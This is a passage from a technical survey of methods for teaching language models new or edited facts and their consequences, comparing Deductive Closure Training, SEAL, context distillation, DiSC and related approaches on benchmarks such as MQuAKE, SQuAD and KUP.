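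How much can an edit gain from this kind of training? Akyürek and colleagues analyse an idealised version of DCT, with one implication per seed, no consistency step, and training to convergence on unlimited generated text. Seeds and implications are both question-answer pairs. Summing over the seeds z, the trained model gives answer a to question q with probability

$$p_{DCT}(a\mid q)=\sum_{z}w(z)\;p_{LM}(a\mid q,z)$$

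This is a weighted average of the original model's probabilities with a seed in its prompt, and the weight w(z) is the probability that the question came from seed z. They use it to prove that DCT improves accuracy on a question if the seeds are usually correct and a correct seed in the prompt helps enough. If a single edit e is the only seed, the average has one term:

$$p_{DCT}(a\mid q)=p_{LM}(a\mid q,e)$$

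In this idealised case, the edited model answers exactly as the original model would with the edit in its prompt, so it can't draw any conclusion that the original couldn't. If the original model hasn't learned that Japan has an emperor, generating more text won't enable the edited model to identify Lena's head of state.

### Correlative implications

A model may have learned a fact and still not use it when it generates implications directly from the edit. Akyürek and colleagues therefore tried a second prompt, which has the model list five facts related to the edit and then combine them with the edit. They call the results correlative implications. For Lena, the model might first generate "The head of state of Japan is the emperor" and "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", and then generate the implication that Lena's head of state is the emperor.

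The prompt demonstrates this with one worked example, based on the false claim that Stephen Hawking was born and raised in Russia. The example lists Russia's language, head of state, continents, capital and currency, followed by conclusions such as "The capital of Stephen Hawking's home country is Moscow".

Akyürek and colleagues tested both prompts on MQuAKE's invented edits and scored only the multi-hop questions. They had the model turn each generated statement into a question, with the statement itself as the answer, and trained Llama-2-7B on these pairs with LoRA for 30 epochs. The table gives accuracy after 10 edits.

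| Method, 10 edits | Multi-hop accuracy | Reported error |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the edits | 0.7% | ±1.5 |
| Fine-tuning on continuations | 4.4% | ±2.9 |
| MEMIT | 11.1% | ±2.9 |
| DCT, simple implications | 20.0% | ±6.7 |
| DCT, correlative implications | 41.7% | ±5.0 |
| DCT, both kinds | 30.0% | ±6.7 |

Continuations are text the model writes with the edit in its prompt, without being asked for implications. MeLLo, which stores new facts in an external memory instead of changing the weights, scored 15.3%.

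DCT's lead over fine-tuning and MEMIT is large compared with the reported errors, but the order of the three DCT variants is less certain. Training on both kinds of implications scored lower than training on the correlative ones alone. Each edit has three test questions, so a run with 10 edits has only 30, and each question is worth more than three points.

The reported errors are doubtful. Akyürek and colleagues describe them as standard errors over three runs, but the standard error of three non-negative scores averaging 0.7% can't exceed 0.7 percentage points. The fine-tuning score is probably unusually low, since the same baseline reached 9.0% with 20 edits. DCT's scores fall as edits accumulate, to 15.4% for the best variant at 1,000 edits.

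It is also unclear how general the gain is. The conclusions in the Hawking example have the same form as MQuAKE's questions, which are about things like the capital of the country where someone was born, so the prompt steers the model towards writing the kind of statement that the test covers. The result isn't spurious, since the model still has to supply the right facts for each edit, but a user who doesn't know which questions will come up can't tailor the prompt in this way.

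### False and missing implications

Akyürek and colleagues also read samples of what the model had generated for MQuAKE.

| Share of generated statements | Simple | Correlative |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly implied by the edit | 30% | 36% |
| Plausible given the edit | 78% | 69% |
| Containing information supplied by the model | 24% | 33% |

Most of the training text therefore consists of guesses. One edit changed the sport of the basketball player Chauncey Billups to pesäpallo. The model generated the correct statement that pesäpallo is popular in Finland, and from it inferred that Billups was born there. DCT trains on this inference in the same way as on the edit.

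The worked examples encourage such guesses. One gives "Stephen Hawking has knowledge of Russian language" as a logical implication of his being born and raised in Russia, but this is only probable, like the consequences that an edit to Lena's citizenship leaves open. Another, in the prompt for simple implications, is that the city where Hawking was born is in Russia. This holds if his city of birth changes along with the country, but a model that still stores Oxford as his birthplace could infer that Oxford is in Russia.

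Correlative implications had the higher score even though fewer of them were plausible. This is possible because the test covers only consequences that should hold, so a false belief about where Billups was born doesn't lower the score unless a question happens to depend on it. Akyürek and colleagues didn't measure locality in this experiment, so the 41.7% doesn't measure how many other facts the training damaged.

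DCT also misses many true implications because it does only one round of inference from the edit. A second round could derive "Lena's head of state lives in Tokyo" from "Lena's head of state is Japan's emperor". Akyürek and colleagues mention a multi-hop version as a possible extension but didn't test one. MQuAKE's chains have up to four facts, so for the longer ones the model would still have to join some of the facts itself, which edited models do badly.

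In the Hawking example, all five related facts are about Russia, the new object of the edit. Such facts help with questions that continue from the new object, such as the one about Lena's head of state (Compositionality I in RippleEdits). To answer the question about the citizenship of the founder of Lena's firm (Compositionality II), the model would have to recall facts that lead to Lena, and the prompt includes no request for them.

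### Reversed relations

Some consequences follow from an edit without any background knowledge. If Karen Lawrence is Jennifer Lawrence's mother, then Jennifer Lawrence is Karen Lawrence's child, yet a model trained on the first sentence often can't answer a question about the second. This failure is called the reversal curse. Akyürek and colleagues tested DCT on an existing benchmark for it, using their general-purpose implication prompt, which contains no instruction to generate reversed statements.

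| Training statements | Question order | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on continuations | DCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child to parent | As trained | 95.3% | 57.3% | 87.9% |
| Child to parent | Reversed | 2.2% | 7.1% | 48.3% |
| Person to description | As trained | 83.7% | 54.3% | 81.3% |
| Person to description | Reversed | 3.7% | 27.0% | 10.7% |
| Description to person | As trained | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
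| Description to person | Reversed | 3.0% | 1.0% | 15.7% |

The gain on parents and children is large, but it came with a seven-point drop on the facts as trained. The other two gains are small. Plain continuations did better than DCT on the descriptions that came after the person's name, such as "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany".

Reversed accuracy did not consistently rise with how often the model wrote a reversed statement during generation. The model wrote one for 22% of the parent statements, 6% of those that began with a person, and 43% of those that began with a description. Accuracy was 48.3% on the parent questions but only 15.7% on the group that began with a description. This suggests that having the right sentence in the training text isn't always enough, and that something else helped with the parents. The celebrities are real, so the model may have encountered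 some of the pairs before.

Most of the other implications on this benchmark were paraphrases or trivialities such as "Jennifer Lawrence has a mother".

### SEAL: rewarding the implications that work

DCT treats all implications alike, although some must be more useful as training text than others. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a model to write the useful ones. Their framework, SEAL, borrows DCT's use of implications but has the model generate them from whole passages of text. The passages add information and needn't contradict anything the model stores.

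SEAL has two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a list of implications, which Zweiger and colleagues call a self-edit. They then fine-tune a copy of the model with LoRA on the passage and on each line of the list, and ask the copy questions about the passage without showing it the passage. The outer loop trains the model to write self-edits that lead to high accuracy on those questions. For a passage C with questions τ, it maximises the expected reward

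$$\mathbb E_{(C,\tau)}\;\mathbb E_{SE\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid C)}\big[\,r(SE,\tau,\theta)\,\big]$$

where SE is the self-edit and r its reward. The reward depends on the weights of a model that has yet to be trained, so nobody can differentiate through it directly. Zweiger and colleagues treat it as a constant, which gives the gradient estimate

$$\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}r_{ij}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(SE_{ij}\mid C_i)$$

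for M self-edits on each of N passages. If the reward is 1 for a good self-edit and 0 for a bad one, the bad ones drop out of the sum, and what remains is ordinary fine-tuning on the good ones. More elaborate reinforcement learning algorithms proved unstable in this setting.

Each round used 50 passages from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset built on short passages. The model wrote five self-edits for every passage. Zweiger and colleagues tested each self-edit in three small training runs, kept the best self-edit for each passage, and fine-tuned the model to produce it. The 750 training runs in each round took about six hours on two H100 processors.

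After two rounds they tested Qwen2.5-7B on 200 other passages, one at a time, with 974 questions in all. GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

| Training text | Accuracy without the passage |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own implications | 39.7% |
| The passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and implications after two rounds of SEAL | 47.0% |

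Fine-tuning on the passage alone gave the model almost no usable knowledge. Training on implications the model generated itself added six points, and reinforcement learning added another seven, which brought it level with the much larger GPT-4.1.

But it isn't clear that the model learned to infer more. The example self-edits in Zweiger and colleagues' paper grow longer and more detailed each round, so the researchers tested whether a different prompt could achieve the same thing.

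| Prompt | Before reinforcement learning | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7% | 47.0% |
| List implications, "a long list" | 49.3% | 51.8% |
| List implications, "a very long list" | 45.0% | 52.1% |
| Rewrite the passage in different ways | 49.4% | 55.6% |
| Rewrite it as questions and answers | 37.3% | 48.7% |

Asking the model for "a long list" of implications improved results more than two rounds of reinforcement learning on the original prompt did. It also worked better than training on GPT-4.1's implications, so the smaller model's weaker reasoning can't have been the main obstacle. Reinforcement learning improved results with every prompt, by 2.5 to 11.4 points.

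Rewriting the passage gave the best score, although a paraphrase draws no new conclusions. SQuAD takes its answers from the wording of the passage, so a model can do well by remembering what the passage stated. SEAL's accuracy is therefore closer to a measure of reliability than of propagation. It shows that varied restatements help a model store a text, but doesn't show that the model can combine the text with its other knowledge. The question-and-answer format started with the lowest score of the five formats, although the 2025 study *New News* found question-and-answer pairs more effective than implications.

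To use SEAL for edits like Lena's, someone would have to write questions about the entailed facts and supply the correct answers, because the reward depends on them. This might be feasible for training, since a model that had learned to write good implications from a few hundred edits could then write them for edits that have no questions. Zweiger and colleagues didn't try this. They suggest having the model write its own questions while it can still see the passage. For edits, that would bring back DCT's weakness, because the same false implication could be both the training text and the answer used to reward it.

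### Later tests of SEAL

Two studies from 2026 re-ran SEAL's procedure under different conditions, and both got much weaker results. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) left the original passage out of the training text to see what the generated text contributes on its own. They used Qwen3-8B, a newer model that reasons before it answers. With the implications prompt, its score rose from 20.3% to 27.4% after four rounds of training. With the rewriting prompt, its score fell from 50.3% to 40.7%.

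The starting score for rewriting is close to the 49.4% that Zweiger and colleagues got with the passage included, while the score for implications is about half of theirs. This difference would be expected if the questions mostly test recall, because rewrites repeat nearly everything in the passage, while implications leave much of it out. The comparison is loose because Cheong and colleagues changed the model and the grader, kept training settings tuned for the older model, and rewarded two self-edits per passage instead of one. *Agentic-TTT*, an October 2026 paper that uses SEAL's prompt, keeps the passage in the training text.

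Cheong and colleagues also noticed that the rewrites grew shorter each round. They suspect that selection favoured brief, safe paraphrases, which contain fewer errors but also fewer facts. When they showed the model the best and worst earlier instructions for generating training text and let it write its own, accuracy peaked at 45.1% and then declined.

The other study, *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), tested what happens when updates accumulate. Zweiger and colleagues had applied eight self-edits in a row and seen accuracy on the earlier passages decline gradually. Wang, Gupta and colleagues used 100 passages and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A model already trained with SEAL generated all the implications in advance, so the methods differed only in how they applied them. The study's own method, SCoL, has the model select up to 10 of its 28 layers to change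 in each update, and uses reinforcement learning to reward selections that teach the new passage without erasing earlier ones.

| Method | Accuracy on each passage right after its update | Accuracy on earlier passages after all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.17% | – |
| One joint training run on all passages | 26.52% | – |
| SEAL's procedure, one passage after another | 13.70% | 1.30% |
| Always updating the last 10 layers | 28.78% | 20.10% |
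| SCoL | 35.40% | 20.46% |

Under SEAL's procedure the model lost nearly everything, including answers it could give before any training. SCoL retained far more, but always updating the last 10 layers retained almost as much, so most of that benefit came from not updating the other layers. SCoL's 20.46% is still below the model's 28.17% before training.

In the joint run, the model was trained on all the passages and implications together and still scored slightly below the untrained model, so forgetting can't explain the result. Wang and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between training on statements and testing with questions, and compare it to the reversal curse. DCT avoids the mismatch on MQuAKE by turning its implications into questions and answers before training. But Zweiger and colleagues also trained on statements, and their joint run on 200 passages did produce a gain. They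 generated five lists of implications for each passage, while Wang and colleagues generated one, so the amount of text may matter as much as its form.

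## Distilling what the model infers with the new fact in its prompt

Deductive Closure Training writes the model's inferences out as sentences and trains on them, which discards much of the information in the model's output probabilities. With the edit about Lena in its prompt, a model might give "emperor" a probability of 80% as her head of state and "president" 15%, but the sentence it generates contains only one of the two words. Context distillation keeps this information by training on the probabilities themselves.

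The method uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher has the new fact in its prompt, and its weights stay fixed. The student starts from the same weights without the fact in its prompt, and gradient descent adjusts it until it predicts the same next tokens as the teacher. At the start, their predictions differ only because of the fact in the teacher's prompt, so the differences include the effects of whatever the model infers from that fact.

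*Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues, 2024) applies the technique to factual knowledge under the name prompt distillation. It lists earlier uses from 2021 and 2022 that built a persona, a style of answering or detailed instructions into a model's weights.

### The loss, token by token

Let c be the text with the new fact, q a question and a an answer of N tokens. With θ for the teacher's weights and θ′ for the student's, the loss is

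$$\mathcal L(\theta')=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c,q,a_{<i})\;\|\;\pi_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid q,a_{<i})\big)$$

where π is a model's distribution over the next token. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two such distributions over the vocabulary V:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{v\in V}P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

It is zero when P and Q agree and large when Q gives a low probability to tokens that P favours.

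For Lena, c is "Lena is a citizen of Japan", q is "Who heads the state of which Lena is a citizen?", and the answer so far is "The". Suppose the two models assign these invented probabilities to the next token.

| Next token | Teacher | Student before training |
|---|---|---|
| emperor | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| president | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| anything else | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Counting "anything else" as one token, the divergence is 0.80 ln(0.80/0.02) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.90) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.08), or about 2.66. The model computes each token's probability from raw scores called logits. The gradient of the divergence with respect to a token's logit is the student's probability for that token minus the teacher's. For "emperor" this is 0.02 − 0.80 = −0.78, so a training step raises the logit of "emperor" and lowers that of "president" by nearly as much.

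If the question is about Lena's mother, the edit doesn't change the teacher's prediction. The student already matches it, so the loss on that question is zero and doesn't change the weights. The loss also works for consequences that are only probable. If the teacher splits its probability between Japanese and Portuguese as Lena's language, the student learns that uncertainty, whereas training on a generated sentence would push the student toward only one of them. But if the teacher is confident in a wrong answer, the student learns the mistake.

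As in the idealised version of DCT, a perfectly trained student would only match the unedited model with the fact in its prompt.

### Continuations of a definition

*Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues, 2023) applies the technique to knowledge updates. Its new facts are one-sentence definitions of entities that weren't in the model's training data, such as ChatGPT for a model trained before ChatGPT's release. The procedure has three steps.

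1. Prompt a model with the definition and sample five continuations of up to 40 tokens each. The generator can be the model under training or a stronger one. If a continuation doesn't contain the entity's name, put the name at the front.
2. Run the teacher on the definition followed by the continuation, and the student on the continuation alone.
3. Train the student to match the teacher on the tokens that come after the entity's name.

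If the name ends at position ℓ of a continuation with n tokens, the loss is the average divergence over positions ℓ + 1 to n. The loss excludes earlier tokens because the text before them doesn't yet identify the entity. Including them would train the student to predict the definition's content in any sentence.

The team used two benchmarks. Entity Inferences has multiple-choice questions whose answers are easy to guess from the definition. For example, after a definition of Dracula as a horror series, the model should complete "Dracula makes me" with "scared". ECBD (Entity Cloze by Date) blanks out part of a Wikipedia sentence about a recent entity and measures the model's perplexity on the missing words, which is lower when the model assigns them a higher probability. The table gives results for GPT-Neo, which has 1.3 billion parameters.

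| Method | Entity Inferences, target entity | Entity Inferences, other entities | ECBD perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 34.1% | 31.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 57.7% | 18.3% | 28.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition and GPT-3.5's continuations | 66.5% | 28.8% | 28.9 |
| MEND | 41.8% | 34.4% | 35.2 |
| Distillation, own continuations | 61.8% | 32.6% | 26.0 |
| Distillation, GPT-3.5's continuations | 65.9% | 32.5% | 25.3 |
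| Definition in the prompt | 60.0% | 34.1% | 21.9 |

On the easier benchmark, distillation did about as well as putting the definition in the prompt, and it did far less damage to the model's knowledge of other entities than fine-tuning on the definition. On ECBD, it fell well short of prompting, closing 38% of the gap between fine-tuning and prompting with the model's own continuations and 48% with GPT-3.5's. On the larger LLaMA-2-7B, fine-tuning on the definition raised perplexity from 8.6 to 9.0, while distillation on the model's own continuations lowered it to 8.0. Putting the definition in the prompt lowered it to 7.2.

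In an ablation, Padmanabhan and colleagues kept the correct definition in the teacher's prompt but replaced the continuations with ones about other entities. Perplexity still fell from 31.0 to 28.9, and to 26.7 when they put the correct entity's name before the unrelated text. With the correct continuations but a random definition, it rose to 33.6. The student therefore learned mainly from the teacher's probabilities and much less from the words of the training text. In DCT, by contrast, the text has to state a consequence before the model can learn it.

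Padmanabhan and colleagues then trained on up to 150 entities at once, with the continuations shuffled together. Distillation kept most of its benefit, while MEMIT began to worsen perplexity beyond 25 entities. Distillation had no measurable effect on other entities in GPT2-XL but did some harm in GPT-Neo. The researchers did not test more than 150 entities because they lacked the data to test thousands.

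### The 3–4% on MQuAKE

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Akyürek and colleagues, who tested a version of this method as a baseline called "fine-tuning on continuations." On MQuAKE's multi-hop questions, it scored between 3.1% and 4.4% at every number of edits tested, from 10 to 1,000, and in most runs it scored lower than even plain fine-tuning.

The implementation may explain the score near zero. Akyürek and colleagues describe the baseline as context distillation in one place and as fine-tuning on self-generated text in another. If they trained on the sampled words and not on the teacher's probabilities, they left out what made the method work on ECBD, where distillation scored 25.3 and fine-tuning on the same continuations scored 28.9 (lower is better). On Entity Inferences, however, fine-tuning on continuations did slightly better than distillation, so the choice of loss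 alone is unlikely to explain the result.

Another difference is that ECBD's entities are new, so the student has no old answer to unlearn, whereas every invented edit in MQuAKE contradicts something the model has stored. Padmanabhan and colleagues had already found their method weaker on such edits. On 150 CounterFact edits to GPT2-XL, distillation scored 79.3% on the edited facts, compared with 100% for both ROME and fine-tuning. Its score on neighbouring facts fell from 53.7% to 22.8%, though ROME's fell further, to 13.8%.

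The task probably matters most, because on Entity Inferences the definition alone is enough to choose an answer, whereas MQuAKE also requires a stored fact, such as Japan's head of state. A typical continuation of "Lena is a citizen of Japan" might describe her life in Osaka and never mention a head of state. The teacher would name the emperor if the text reached that point, but the loss compares the two models only at positions in the training text. DCT's prompt for correlative implications puts such stored facts into that text. *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that models trained on a passage can't combine its facts because they are trained to produce each new fact only after the words that precede it in the passage.

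### Questions and answers as training text

If the training text has to cover the right topics, questions should do so more reliably than free continuations. In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) compared questions, free continuations and implications on 75 invented news items about mathematics, coding, scientific discoveries, records and public events. Each item comes with five multiple-choice questions. For example, one item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28.

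They tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The two smallest often failed even with the news in the prompt. Models with 3 billion or more parameters answered well with the news in the prompt but poorly after fine-tuning on the news alone. To close this gap, the team had each model generate training text in one of three ways.

| Training text | How the model generates it | Result with Qwen2.5-14B |
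|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | Rewords the news repeatedly | Little or no gain |
| Implications | Reasons about what follows from the news | Clear gain |
| Questions and answers | Writes questions, then answers them in a separate conversation with the news in its prompt | Largest gain |

For the larger models, training on questions and answers nearly matched in-context performance in mathematics and coding but fell further short in the other three fields. It was also the most stable of the three methods as training went on. It is a simplified form of context distillation, because the student trains on the words of the answers rather than the teacher's probabilities.

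Not every question tests propagation. For example, one news item makes a runner called Andres Patel the fastest man over 100 metres, and the question asks who the fastest man is. The calculation with 3 and 4 does require an inference, so the mathematics results are more informative here. This also fits with how little paraphrases helped, since a paraphrase contains none of the fact's consequences. Rewriting worked best in SEAL's tests, which mostly measured recall.

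Park and colleagues also found that models learned almost nothing when the news appeared at the start of each training conversation, before the same questions and answers. They call this contextual shadowing, and it held for every model size and all three kinds of text. It happens because having the news in the context shrinks the gradient. In ordinary fine-tuning, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit is the token's current probability minus one. Without the news, "emperor" might have a probability of 0.02, giving a gradient of −0.98. With the news in the context, the probability might already be 0.99, giving a gradient of only −0.01. The same would happen in distillation if the student had the fact in its prompt, because its predictions would match the teacher's from the start. Training on whole documents may have the same problem, since textbooks and scientific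 papers often define a term before using it.

Training models on the news sometimes also made them worse at using that news when it was in the prompt, but longer training often fixed this.

Kujanpää and colleagues have the model write questions about a passage and answer them with the passage in its prompt, sampling at a high temperature so that the text varies. They then train the student on this text with the full KL loss. Some sampled answers contain errors, but the student is trained to match the teacher's next-token predictions at each position rather than to reproduce the answers. After an error, those predictions can include a correction.

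Kujanpää and colleagues tested the method on four collections of roughly 200 documents each. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuning on the same questions averaged 80.7% across the four, distillation averaged 88.4%, and retrieving passages into the prompt averaged 89.2%. Distillation closed about nine-tenths of the gap between fine-tuning and retrieval. Using a 70-billion-parameter model as the teacher gave no better results on average than using the student's own starting weights. They suspect that part of the student's training went into copying the larger model's style.

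Most of that gain is in reliability, since the test questions ask for spans from the documents. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one document, distillation also improved answers given without the documents, but retrieval remained a strong alternative.

The training took 24 hours on one processor for the 8-billion-parameter model. It lowered the average score on six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test, from 38.3% to 34.0%, compared with 31.9% after fine-tuning. Mixing in unrelated instructions on which the student had to match its original predictions recovered most of the loss, raising the score to 37.2%.

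### Splitting a document in two

Generating text for every new fact is slow. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, avoid it by using the document itself. Their method, DiSC (Distillation via Split Contexts), picks several sentence boundaries in a document. At each one, the teacher reads everything before the boundary and then the next sentence, while the student reads the next sentence alone. The loss is

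$$\mathcal L_{DiSC}=\frac1{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}D_{KL}\big(P_T(s_i\mid s_1\dots s_{i-1})\;\|\;P_S(s_i)\big)$$

where I is the set of chosen sentences. In an article about Lena, the first sentence might report her new citizenship and the second might be "Lena will meet the emperor in May". The teacher finds "emperor" likely because of the first sentence, and the student has to learn to expect it without that sentence. By masking attention between the separate sentences, the team computes all the divergences for a document in one pass through each model.

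DiSC was tested on KUP, a dataset of 500 multiple-choice questions and 5,000 invented news passages that contradict what models have stored. Each method used the learning rate that gave the best KUP score while lowering instruction-following, mathematics and code scores by no more than about five points each. The results are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Method | KUP | Instruction-following | Mathematics | Code |
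|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 80.7% | 49.9% | 78.7% |
| Fine-tuning, best KUP score regardless of losses | 40.9% | 65.8% | 24.5% | 69.5% |
| Fine-tuning within the limit | 36.3% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 81.7% |
| Distillation on generated continuations | 32.1% | 79.4% | 49.2% | 82.3% |
| DiSC | 44.2% | 77.7% | 44.3% | 76.2% |

DiSC learned more than unrestricted fine-tuning and kept most of the skills that fine-tuning erased. It also had the best KUP score within the limit on the other three models, from 37.4% to 44.9%. The team applied the limit loosely in at least one case, since distillation on continuations lowered Qwen3-8B's instruction-following score by nearly ten points.

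Fine-tuning did the most harm to skills the models had gained in post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The correlation between a skill's gain in post-training and its loss in fine-tuning was 0.83 or higher on three of the four models and 0.56 on Qwen3-8B. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal conclude that fine-tuning moves a model back towards its state before post-training. This is a problem for editing a finished assistant, because repeating post-training after each update would cost far too much.

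The row for generated continuations is a re-test of the 2023 method, and it shows that the method can overwrite old knowledge, though less effectively than DiSC. Contradictory facts alone therefore can't explain the very low MQuAKE scores. But KUP's questions mainly test whether the model remembers the new fact, with the outdated one among the options. DiSC teaches consequences only where a later sentence of the document depends on them, and most news reports wouldn't mention Lena's head of state. DiSC's loss also covers every token of a sentence, including those before any name. From a sentence that begins "She will meet", the student might learn to expect the emperor after any "she". The 2023 method avoids this kind of spillover by skipping tokens that come before any name.

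### Answers written by the student

All the methods so far are off-policy, meaning that the student trains on text from a document or text written by the teacher or another model with the fact in its prompt. In on-policy training, the student writes an answer without the fact in its prompt, and the teacher then supplies its own probabilities for the token at each position. The student therefore trains on the kind of text it will produce in use, which works well when a model is learning a skill.

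For new knowledge, by contrast, Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) found in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* that on-policy training scored below every method that used a fixed set of teacher-written answers. They trained two models with 8 billion parameters on 20 documents from each of two collections, one document at a time, and the result held in all four combinations of model and collection.

The first is the direction of the KL divergence. On-policy training usually minimises the reverse divergence, with the student's distribution p_S in first place and the teacher's p_T in second. Its gradient for the logit z of a token v is

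$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}(p_S\|p_T)}{\partial z_v}=p_S(v)\left[\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}-D_{KL}(p_S\|p_T)\right]$$

The factor p_S(v) makes the gradient tiny for any token to which the student assigns a low probability, and new knowledge consists largely of such tokens. With the probabilities from Lena's example, the gradient for "emperor" is about −0.11, compared with −0.78 under the forward divergence. If the student gave "emperor" a probability of only 0.001, the reverse gradient would shrink to about −0.008, while the forward one would stay near −0.80.

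The other cause is that the student's mistakes lead it away from the text it needs to learn. Suppose the correct answer is the code ABCD and the student starts with X. The teacher can only show how to continue from X, so the student gets no practice continuing from A, AB or ABC until it has learned the first letter. Cho and colleagues showed this with a document that assigns random codes to 64 names. With the forward divergence, students trained on teacher-written text learned codes of up to 128 characters, but students trained on their own text failed beyond a few dozen tokens.

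They then varied both factors on real documents. The table gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B on BioASQ, a set of biomedical articles. A correct answer scores 1 if ranked first, 0.5 if ranked second, and so on.

| Who writes the training answers | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| The student | 0.324 | 0.450 |
| The teacher, once before training | – | 0.399 |
| The teacher, anew at every step | 0.310 | 0.464 |

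Whether the loss used the forward or reverse divergence mattered far more than whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. With the forward divergence, training on the student's own answers worked better than training on a fixed set of teacher-written answers, and only slightly worse than training on fresh teacher-written ones. On-policy training is therefore a poor choice for new knowledge mainly when it uses the reverse divergence, as it usually does, or when the answers are long.

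Cho and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive-Policy Distillation, calculates a gate at each token from the forward divergence κ between teacher and student:

$$g=1-e^{-\kappa/\tau}$$

The next token comes from a mixture that gives the teacher weight g and the student weight 1 − g. The loss mixes the forward and reverse divergences with the same weights. Where the models agree, g is close to 0 and training is on-policy. At "emperor" in Lena's example, κ is 2.66, so with the team's setting of τ = 0.3 the teacher gets almost all the weight. That setting scored 0.486 on BioASQ. A much more selective gate, with τ = 10, gave the teacher only 2–3% of the weight on average and still scored 0.444, so a few positions account for most of the shortfall of on-policy training.

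*Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) uses a similar method, in which the student writes by default and the teacher steps in where their predictions diverge, but reports a different ranking. On three tests covering recall, knowledge updates and skills, the method nearly matched on-policy training with 38–69% fewer training tokens, and beat training on teacher-written text. The two studies need not conflict, since student-written answers also beat a fixed teacher-written set in Cho and colleagues' experiment when the loss was right. Still, a student doesn't always learn less from its own outputs.

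### Multi-hop questions written by the model

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) reports the method with the best results on entailed facts. It trains the student on a different kind of question, one that the student can answer only by combining the edit with something it already knows. For Lena, the method works like this:

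1. Write a short background story about how she became a Japanese citizen. The team used Gemini 3 for this, and suggests that a news report could serve the same purpose in practice.
2. Have the unedited model list facts related to the edit, such as "Japan's head of state is the emperor".
3. Have it combine each of them with the edit into a question, such as "Who heads the state of which Lena is a citizen?", and discard questions that don't depend on the edit.
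4. Have the teacher answer the questions with the story in its prompt.
5. Train the student, a copy of the model with a LoRA adapter, to match the teacher's probabilities. The student gets the story in only a tenth of cases.

The teacher's answers can contain the final answer alone or include the reasoning as well. The team tested both kinds on Qwen3-32B, using MQuAKE questions that depend on one to four edited facts. As a control, they ran the same distillation on reworded direct questions about the edit. The last two columns show the edited model's results when it answered at once and when it reasoned step by step first.

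| Method | Edited facts, answered at once | Multi-hop, answered at once | Multi-hop, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 97.6% | 17.6% | 14.2% |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 100% | 23.7% | 27.1% |
| Distillation on direct questions, final answers | 99.8% | 36.0% | 41.8% |
| Distillation on direct questions, with reasoning | – | – | 60.8% |
| Distillation on multi-hop questions, final answers | 98.6% | 89.0% | 43.6% |
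| Distillation on multi-hop questions, with reasoning | – | – | 83.0% |

ICE, an earlier method that distils answers to direct questions about the edit, scored 18.0% and 22.0% on the multi-hop questions.

The control student and the multi-hop student both stored the edits almost perfectly and trained with the same loss, but the control answered 36.0% of the multi-hop questions correctly and the multi-hop student 89.0%. This supports the explanation that distillation on continuations scores low on MQuAKE because a student learns the teacher's inferences on the topics its training text covers and few of the others. The multi-hop student also kept more of its knowledge of neighbouring facts, scoring 83.3% against the control's 61.2%, though the unedited model scored 96.5%.

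It is less clear how far the student has learned to infer. Its training questions may have covered the same consequences as the test, because the related facts that a model lists about a country are likely to include its capital and head of state. When Gao and colleagues reworded the test questions into forms absent from training, the step-by-step score hardly changed, from 83.0% to 82.8%. The score therefore doesn't depend on the wording of the training questions, but it may still depend on their content. Testing the student on relations left entirely out of the training questions would show whether it does.

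The 89.0% is also not comparable with DCT's 41.7%, because Qwen3-32B is a much larger and newer model than Llama-2-7B, and Gao and colleagues removed illogical edits and questions that the unedited model got wrong. Because of this filtering, accuracy on the original facts is close to 100%, and the method closes about 87% of the gap between AlphaEdit's accuracy and that level.

When the team applied the edits in five batches, accuracy on earlier edits declined only modestly. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did not fall, and training on half the questions gave similar results. On ReCoE, which tests comparisons, counting and sorting with edited facts, distillation on multi-hop questions averaged 78.9%, compared with 65.5% for distillation on direct questions.

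### Inferences the student doesn't acquire

Distillation loses specific details first. With the document in its prompt, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.748 on Cho and colleagues' BioASQ questions, but the best student reached only 0.486. On questions about research papers, the scores were 0.764 and 0.558. The students were trained for a fixed ten passes over the training questions, so more training might narrow the gap. But the analysis of the gradient and the experiment with random codes both suggest that long or surprising details will be learned last.

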